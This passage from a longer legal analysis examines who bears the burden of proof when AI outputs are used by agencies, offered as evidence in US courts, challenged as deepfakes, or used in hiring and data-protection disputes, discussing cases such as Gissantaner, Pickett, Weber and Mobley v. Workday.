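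On 7 May 2026, District Judge McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in SDNY Blog, *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*).

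The earlier dispute over documents matters more for the burden of proof. American courts review an agency's decision on the whole record of what the decision-makers considered, and the agency may not defend it with reasons it thought of later. The government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that she could not review the decision on those documents and ordered the government to complete the record. The government then produced about 3,700 more, including the first evidence that officials had used ChatGPT. An agency that relies on a language model has good reason to keep its prompts and the answers, because without them it may be unable to defend the decision.

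The final ruling rested on discrimination and lack of authority, so it leaves open what an agency acting within its powers must prove about a model's accuracy. The claimants also included three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which could pursue the missing documents for months. Few people who receive a letter about a benefit debt could do the same.

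## AI output as expert evidence in court

A court reviewing an agency's decision examines the agency's grounds, but at a trial the judge or jury relies on an AI output directly, for example when a prosecutor offers a fraud flag as evidence of fraud. In US federal courts, a party that presents an output through an expert witness must first persuade the judge that it is reliable, or the jury never hears it. A party that presents the same output without an expert may face a much weaker test. Since 2023 a committee of judges and lawyers has been considering whether a new rule should close this gap.

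### What the proponent must show under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses in civil and criminal cases. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Before trial, the proponent discloses the expert's opinions and the basis for them.
2. The opponent asks the judge to exclude the evidence.
3. The judge decides whether the proponent has met the rule's requirements, sometimes after questioning the expert at a hearing.
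4. If so, the jury hears the evidence and may still reject it after cross-examination. If not, the trial goes on without it, and a party with no other evidence on the point usually loses.

The expert must be qualified, and the proponent must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods behind it are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

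Suppose a bank sues a customer over an allegedly fraudulent payment and calls a data scientist to testify that its detector flagged it. The detector in the earlier example catches 95% of frauds, but only 16% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. The scientist might satisfy the first three requirements with a good validation study. If he then told the jury that the customer was 95% likely to have committed fraud, he would fail the fourth, because the study does not support that conclusion.

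In 2023 the federal judiciary amended Rule 702 to state the standard of proof, more likely than not, in its text. The Supreme Court had already applied that standard to such preliminary questions in 1987. But according to Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, many courts and lawyers had been treating the rule's requirements as questions for the jury about how much weight to give the testimony (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A judge might have let an expert apply a detector to self-employed customers after testing it only on salaried ones, reasoning that the other side could raise the mismatch in cross-examination. The amended rule makes clear that the judge must first find it more likely than not that the detector works for the self-employed. The amendment also reworded the fourth requirement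 to keep experts from claiming more than their methods support.

The committee has since proposed writing the same standard into Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions about admissibility in general. Unless another rule provided otherwise, the proponent would have to establish each preliminary fact by a preponderance of the evidence.

A judge does not have to rule on reliability if nobody objects. The rule therefore gives little protection to a defendant whose lawyer does not realise that an AI output can be challenged, even though the other side bears the burden of persuasion.

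### How judges recognise a reliable method

The main guidance comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider:

- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
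- whether there are standards controlling how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

A judge may rely on some of these factors and pass over others. For an AI system, the first and third call for the kind of validation study described earlier. Commercial systems often do badly on the second because the developer has published little about them. The fourth could cover, for example, which version the laboratory ran and what score it counted as a match.

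Some states, including New York and California, still use versions of an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector test. Under *Frye*, the proponent must show that specialists in the field generally accept the method. The judge does not have to evaluate error rates, which helps judges without scientific training. But courts may exclude a new AI tool with excellent test results because few specialists know it, and may admit an old technique whose error rate nobody has measured. The outcome also depends heavily on which specialists count, since forensic scientists who use a program every day may accept it while software engineers may want to see its code first.

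### DNA-mixture software

Courts have applied both tests to programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. A DNA profile records the two variants a person has at each of about 20 places in the genome. A laboratory instrument displays the variants in a sample as peaks. If three people have touched a gun, a sample from it may show up to six real peaks at each place. Some real peaks are missing when a person left only a few cells, and copying the DNA adds small false ones.

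Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele try many combinations of genotypes (pairs of variants) that could have produced the peaks and give more weight to those that fit better. They then calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the peaks if the suspect and two unknown people contributed, divided by the probability of the peaks if three unknown people did.

Suppose that at one place in the DNA only a single genotype fits the peaks, the suspect has it, and so does one unrelated person in ten. The likelihood ratio at that place is 1/0.1 = 10. If a second genotype, also found in one person in ten, fits equally well, the program gives each half the weight, and the ratio falls to 0.5/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5. The program then multiplies the ratios for all the places together. Eight places at 10 give 100 million, while eight at 5 give about 390,000. Modest differences in how a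 program weighs ambiguous peaks can therefore greatly change the final figure.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found a pistol in the Michigan house where Daniel Gissantaner lived, and as a convicted felon he could not lawfully possess it. The DNA on the gun came from three people. STRmix attributed about 7% of it to him and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed that decision. Scientists could test STRmix on mixtures they had made themselves, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, and many laboratories used it. The court accepted the articles even though the developers had written many of them, because other scientists had reviewed them. In one study, STRmix wrongly favored inclusion for about 1% of some 300,000 known non-contributors, mostly with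 low likelihood ratios.

That study is good evidence that STRmix rarely gives strong evidence against the wrong person. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 49 million. Even if none of the 300,000 had scored that high, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one non-contributor in 100,000 does. But the judge had to decide whether the method was reliable, not whether 49 million was the right number, so the jury could hear the figure and the defence could challenge it.

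*State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey case, concerned what the defence needs to mount such an attack. Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a ski mask and a gun that police had recovered after a fatal shooting. New Jersey still applied *Frye* in criminal cases, and the defence asked for the source code so that its experts could contest general acceptance. The company that makes TrueAllele offered to let a defence expert inspect the code and take handwritten notes, but the expert could not copy anything and would owe $1 million if the material got out. The company's founder estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, though a reader would presumably use software to find the parts that matter.

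The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, which lets experts examine trade secrets without publishing them. The defence first had to justify its request. The court considered how specific the request was, whether it had a rational basis (including support from expert testimony), and how well a protective order could safeguard the company's property. The court also had evidence that code could matter. Outsiders had found a flaw in FST, New York's DNA program, and a coding error in STRmix had affected results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

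New York's highest court ruled the other way on the same program in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It held that validation studies and peer-reviewed publications had shown that TrueAllele was generally accepted, and that the defendant had not explained why he still needed the source code. In Cen and colleagues' count of TrueAllele proceedings, courts refused access to the code more often than they granted it.

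The two courts disagreed about whether testing a program can replace inspecting its code. Inspection can reveal faults that testing misses because they appear only in unusual samples, but it doesn't provide an error rate. The disagreement also affects the burden of proof, because although the prosecution in both states has to establish general acceptance, a defendant without the code has to challenge the prosecution's studies without being able to examine the program's workings.

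### An expert who could not explain a chatbot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert estimated how much the trust had lost because a trustee kept a property in the Bahamas. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, but had nothing comparable to the years of published studies on DNA programs to support its use. On the witness stand, he could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it reached its answers.

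The judge himself asked Copilot, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, but the question has one right answer for any given set of assumptions, and an ordinary calculator gives it every time. The damages claim failed for other reasons too, including the dates the expert had used.

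He also said that in future cases before him, a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Nobody had offered proof that Copilot was reliable in general or for this task. A county court's ruling does not bind other courts, but expert witnesses now have good reason to keep a record of their prompts. In a more recent multimillion-dollar lawsuit, an expert's use of ChatGPT to help write his report also backfired, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

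Weber's expert could have recomputed the figure in a spreadsheet without the chatbot. When the output is a judgment that only the model can make, experts don't have that option and need evidence about the model.

### Output without an expert

In all these cases, an expert presented the output. Rule 702 applies to AI when a testifying expert uses it to reach her conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

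Such a witness still has to authenticate the output by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the proponent claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can do this by describing the process that produced the output and showing that the process gives an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets the proponent replace the witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. The opponent may still object that the result is unreliable, since the certificate establishes only where the result came from. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a law professor's call to abolish Rule 901(b)(9).

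The rule against hearsay does not fill the gap either. It generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court, but a machine is not a person. As an extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

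The Department of Justice told the committee in May 2026 that parties were not yet presenting AI evidence without experts, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said they already were, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. She thought a plain copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but that one should be available when investigators feed the data into an AI tool that infers who worked with whom.

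Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. Someone looking only for chatbot conclusions would miss the pattern-finding tools that worry Owens. Counting published opinions also understates the problem, because courts rarely publish opinions about evidence that nobody contests.

### Two drafts of Rule 707

The committee proposed a new rule for AI evidence offered without an expert witness. It published a first draft for comment in August 2025 and reworked it in May 2026. Both versions would apply only to output that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a human witness gave it as an opinion.

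| | 2025 draft | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of AI, using a definition from a 2020 statute |
| What it exempts | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
| What the proponent must show | Rule 702's four requirements, by cross-reference | The same requirements, written out |
| Whether an expert is necessary | No | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
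| Notice to the opponent | Mentioned only in the accompanying note | Required |

The change in coverage responded to complaints that "machine-generated" could include emails and faxes. The new definition of AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An accounting program such as Horizon, which only adds and subtracts, would probably not meet this definition. The exemption for facts that need no proof covers facts such as driving distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept.

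The requirement for an expert addressed a more serious objection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, supported the goals of the 2025 draft but argued that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence, because a party might read the rule as permission to offer an AI analysis in place of a witness. The committee considered three versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert before the judge but lets the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, understood this to mean that the expert could sometimes give evidence in writing.

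The draft note that accompanies the rule contains questions for judges to consider:

- Is the training data representative enough for the people involved in this case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer examined it, and can they and the opponent get access, for example through research licences?
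- Has the opponent learned enough about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose?

Under the fourth and fifth questions, a company that refuses access to its code or licences makes it harder for its customers to use the output in court. A prosecutor choosing between two DNA programs would have a reason to prefer the more open one. In *Pickett*, the defence had to justify its request for access, whereas under the draft a lack of access would count against the proponent.

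The committee expects judges, in most cases, to exclude the output of a system whose reasoning nobody can explain. The proponent can avoid exclusion by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. A developer with the money for large studies may therefore get its system's output admitted when a competitor with an equally accurate system cannot.

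Even output that meets all these requirements is hard to challenge in front of a jury. A human expert has to answer questions, and jurors can see her hesitate. The opponent of an AI output could use reports, data, contrary experts and the system's own inconsistent answers, and the committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group of corporate and defence lawyers, asks whether this is enough when no expert is available for cross-examination. Requiring an expert at trial, as one version of Rule 707 did, would have solved the problem but made the rule duplicate Rule 702.

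### Objections to the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the 2025 draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Some opponents wanted to wait to see how the technology developed, while others wanted standards written for AI. Testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) at its January hearing criticised the draft for making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms.

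Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, advised against separate standards. Experts often use AI, so a judge would have to apply one set of standards to the expert and another to the tool. The same program might then pass in one case and fail in the next, depending on who presented it. Capra did accept the suggestion to write out the four requirements in full.

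The Department of Justice would prefer no rule. It argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. It also expected disputes over familiar technologies that combine AI with other software, and disagreement among judges about which systems are established enough to need no proof. Roth predicted that courts would settle that question after a transition. Her stronger point was that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from a tool like Cellebrite through an ordinary witness, without the scrutiny that Rule 702 requires.

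Rule 611 lets a judge demand more, but it doesn't require the proponent to show anything. Someone has to notice the problem and persuade the judge to act. Rule 707 would also depend on objections in practice, but the opponent would learn from the required notice that there was something to object to.

### Suspected deepfakes

An output can be unreliable even when everyone knows AI produced it. With a deepfake, a fabricated recording or image that looks genuine, the parties dispute whether AI was involved at all. Under the current rule, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. A witness who recognises the people in it is usually sufficient, although a good fake would fool that witness too.

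The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) would shift the burden in two steps. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. If the evidence on authenticity were evenly balanced, the judge would exclude the item, whereas today it would go to the jury. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video would not ordinarily be enough at the second step.

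The first step is meant to stop lawyers from calling every unfavorable recording a deepfake. Without it, prosecutors might have to prove that every video was real. The committee also worried about the "liar's dividend", the advantage that guilty people gain when jurors doubt all recordings.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how anyone could make the first showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that a file's context, such as the device it came from, can reveal that it is fake. In a September memo described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), he proposed a list of signs that could support a challenge, including missing metadata (information a device stores with a file), inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, no original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and the proponent's known use of generative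 AI. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight items describe anything a person could see or hear in the recording itself.

Some of these signs are weak evidence. Missing metadata is almost as likely in a real recording as in a fake, because messaging apps commonly strip it. The proponent also holds most of the useful records, which was the sub-postmasters' problem with the error log. Furman thought the first step might still be fairly easy, because a defendant could swear that he was not the person in the video. Capra said that the judge would have to find such evidence sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, most defendants with something to lose could shift the burden, but if it is not, an innocent person facing a perfect fake may have nothing else to offer.

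Several committee members doubted that deepfakes differ enough from other forgeries to need their own rule. Courts have long dealt with forged signatures, and presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect, and unusually persuasive because jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of the defendant.

### A survey, a postponement and a symposium

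The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal trial judges whether they had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied (a 45% response rate), only 15 had. Among those who had not, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules changed.

The survey measures how often people raise the issue, and fakes may reach court much more often than that. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to another person's indictment. The case ended without a ruling on authenticity, and the fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The committee heard about the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. State courts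 may see more fakes than federal courts, particularly in family disputes.

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided not to proceed with either draft for the time being. The revised Rule 707 had changed enough to need a second round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from engineers and trial lawyers first. Federal rules take years to make, so even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. The federal defender on the committee favoured publishing it anyway to gather information, but another member replied that the public expects a published draft to be one the committee is ready to adopt.

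Brinsa reports that when the experts came to Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images, and that each company marks its output in its own way. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell media made by recent models from the real thing. Both work on systems for labelling the origin of files, so they have a professional interest in that alternative to detection, but their warning was also an admission about their own companies' products. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the warning alongside the survey's 15 cases.

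If they are right, a judge examining a recording is no more likely than a juror to spot a fake. Judges would still have some advantage under Rule 901(c), because they would see many disputes and could weigh evidence about a file's history before a jury saw the recording.

Neither rule now looks likely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the definition of AI. For now, federal judges must apply Rules 702 and 901 as they stand.

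### Treating AI as an absent witness

In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, Bellin proposes closing the gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. As Solum reproduces the argument, a witness generally cannot testify about what another person told him, and people are more complex than any machine. If the rule covered AI, the officer could not simply report ChatGPT's conclusion. Bellin stresses that much AI evidence would still be admissible, because the hearsay rules already provide a way to identify statements worth hearing.

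Unlike Rule 707, the proposal does not require a court to decide whether an output resembles an expert's opinion, though it would still need a definition of AI. It would exclude AI outputs by default, leaving the proponent to find an exception or call an expert, who may in some circumstances rely on material that the jury cannot hear.

The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. This objection is weaker against Bellin's approach than it seems, since the hearsay rule is meant to keep out statements whose maker the other side cannot question, and that is true of every AI output.

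The hearsay exceptions are a bigger difficulty because the choice of exception would decide who bears the burden. Under the existing exception for business records, a company can generally introduce records that it makes routinely, and the opponent has to show that they are untrustworthy. Under the residual exception, the proponent must persuade the judge that a statement is trustworthy. If the business records exception applied unchanged to AI, a court might admit a bank's daily log of fraud flags without a validation study, and the customer would have to discredit the detector. A system could get this easier treatment simply because a company uses it every day.

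### Disclosure without a new burden in England

English reformers are considering a lighter measure for civil cases. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended in October that expert witnesses declare any use of AI in preparing their reports. The declaration should give enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. Ordinary witnesses would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. Lawyers would not have to declare AI help with other documents that name the lawyer responsible.

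An expert who made the declaration would not have to prove that the tool works. English civil procedure has no equivalent of a Rule 702 hearing, at which the proponent must establish reliability. Judges control expert evidence mainly by deciding whether to permit it and how much weight to give it. England's presumption that computers work correctly would also remain. The Council recommended only disclosure, whereas the judge in *Weber* also wanted a hearing on reliability.

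Disclosure takes little effort and helps an opponent learn that there is an AI output to challenge, which a burden of proof does not ensure by itself. If Weber's expert had worked under the English proposal, the other side would have known about Copilot before he testified and could have asked for his prompts in advance. But a party would still need the money and expertise to use what it learned. Experts may also fail to declare AI that they do not know they are using, such as a model inside their accounting or imaging software.

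## Discrimination and data protection claims over automated decisions

A job applicant rejected by software usually learns only that she did not get the job, whereas an expert witness who declares that she used an AI tool alerts the other side that there is something to test. American discrimination law and European data protection law can both move the burden of proof from the applicant to the company. Under American law she must first show how a practice affects a whole group of people, while under European law she mostly has to show that a company used her data to make a decision about her.

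### Disparate impact in three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

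The Justice Department's legal advisers oppose the way federal agencies have applied the doctrine, but the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out its three steps clearly:

1. The claimant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
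3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court gave the employer only the burden of production at the second step of a disparate-impact case. Once the employer offered evidence of a business reason, the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in 1991, and the employer now also has the burden of persuasion. If the evidence on whether a résumé-scoring model is justified is evenly balanced, the employer now loses, but would have won under *Wards Cove*.

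### How large a gap counts

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the four-fifths guideline, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A significance test asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. The two can disagree, as three invented employers with the same kind of screening software show:

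| | Small firm | Large firm | National chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 men, 50 women | 500 men, 500 women | 50,000 men, 50,000 women |
| Men who pass | 15 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 15,000 (30%) |
| Women who pass | 11 (22%) | 110 (22%) | 14,500 (29%) |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Chance of so large a gap if the software treated men and women alike | 36% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

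At the large firm, 260 of 1,000 applicants pass, or 26%. If sex made no difference, the gap between men's and women's pass rates would have a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 8-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, and courts usually look for at least two or three. The small firm has the same ratio, but four more successful women would have closed its gap, so the ratio proves little there.

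The chain easily passes the four-fifths test, although its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If women had passed at the men's rate, 500 more would have passed at the chain, compared with 40 at the large firm. The guidelines allow agencies to count smaller differences that are both statistically and practically significant, so the claimant would have to argue that a gap of one percentage point matters in practice.

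A significant gap between men and women does not establish its cause. If the women had less experience on average, the claimant's expert needs the applications to compare men and women with similar experience.

### Why software makes the first step hard

In *Griggs* everyone knew which test the company used, but an applicant today may not know whether software scored her, which product it was, or whether a recruiter saw the score. Under Title VII, if she proves that the elements of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, so she doesn't have to work out which of a model's hundreds of inputs produced the disparity. But she still needs to know what happened to the other applicants, along with their sex, race or age, and the company may never have collected that information.

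European equality law is more generous to claimants on this point. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if employees cannot understand a pay system, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. She still needs the pay averages to make that showing.

The second step is difficult for the employer because it requires a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds. A content study shows that a test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires. A criterion study, the natural choice for a machine-learning score, shows that people with higher scores perform better in the job. However, the employer can usually observe the job performance of only the people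 it hired, and managers' ratings of them may carry the same bias the claimant alleges.

At the third step, a less discriminatory alternative is easier to find for software than for a written exam. A developer can train many versions of a model, some of which may be equally accurate with a smaller gap between groups. The claimant can hardly do this without the model and its training data, so she must prove something the developer could check much more easily.

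### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to it. The ruling also matters for proof, because it allows a lawsuit against the company that holds much of the evidence.

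In May 2025 the judge let Mobley's age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 could join. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a later ruling that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday is headquartered in the state. By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking class status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

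Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's response of 10 November. Workday opposes the proposed classes, which it says could include millions of applicants over six years, and wants to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. Its arguments mostly concern the first step:

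- The three challenged features, which match applicants to jobs or suggest past applicants to recruiters, came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them.
- For most people in the collective, there is no evidence that any of these features scored or sorted them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
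- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. The useful comparison is whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others. That comparison requires the applicants' ages, so the third argument is the most damaging. A company can therefore benefit from not collecting information.

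The first argument may cause Workday trouble later. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a single validation study would cost very little per customer. But if the results vary so much with customers' settings that a court cannot judge them together, one study cannot validate the software for every customer either.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants will have to pursue their claims separately, as the sub-postmasters did at first. If the age claim survives, the defence will also be easier to prove than under Title VII. The employer has the burden of persuasion, but it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

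### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In December the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025).

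Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abolished the "effects test" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act from 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral practice that disadvantaged one group. The National Consumer Law Center notes that a lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the change, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read to allow them.

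The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on hiring, dated 9 June 2026, goes furthest on the burden of proof. It concludes that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related" and that only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The claimant would have to prove that an alternative works just as well, and would lose if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. An unvalidated résumé scorer would probably pass, since comparing a résumé with a job posting is plausibly related to hiring. For an opaque tool, the presumption of job-relatedness resembles England's presumption that computers work.

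The opinion argues that a stricter rule pushes employers towards racial quotas, because almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than others and an employer may adjust its results by race to avoid a lawsuit. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held that discarding the exam was itself unlawful discrimination. The worry is realistic for software, because a developer can adjust a model until every group passes at a similar rate. But an employer can also defend itself by validating the tool, which doesn't require balancing results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that validation is too onerous, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each kind of study.

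Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, have published a reply. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they reject both the constitutional argument and the proposed standards of proof, and criticise the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues for the doctrine in cases involving AI. She warns that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. A requirement to prove intent is of little use against such a system, because there may have been no intent.

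The statute has not changed, and courts do not have to follow the opinion. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII. The EEOC planned to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the plan to the White House for review. Employers would then lose an accepted method of proving job-relatedness, but would still have to prove it whenever a claimant got past the first step.

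Claimants could also lose the statistics they need for the first step of a claim. The EEOC's agenda includes ending the requirement to keep records that allow people to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces. If nobody keeps these statistics, claims can become much harder to bring even when the burden of proof stays where it was.

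Some states have kept or extended their own rules, so an applicant's chance of shifting the burden of proof increasingly depends on where she lives. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as having strict laws on lending discrimination. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Colorado has a separate law on companies' duties when they use automated decisions.

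### The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations that process data about identifiable people. Article 5 requires them, among other things, to use the data lawfully and fairly and to keep it accurate. Under Article 5(2), the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If a bank cannot show where the data behind a score came from or why it was entitled to use it, that counts against the bank.

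In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a damages claim brought after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. Claimants still have to prove that they suffered damage and that a breach of the GDPR caused it. Proving causation can be difficult for a loan applicant who might have been refused anyway.

The accuracy duty in Article 5 of the GDPR is mainly about data, so it does not clearly require a company to prove that its predictions are good. A bank must have the right income for an applicant, but a 20% risk of default is a forecast, and it is much less clear what would make a forecast inaccurate under Article 5. The GDPR's preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, but it only guides interpretation.

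Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

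The word "solely" gives a company reason to argue that an employee made the decision, as UnitedHealth and Canada's immigration authorities did. When Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Only Uber had the records of what its reviewers did.

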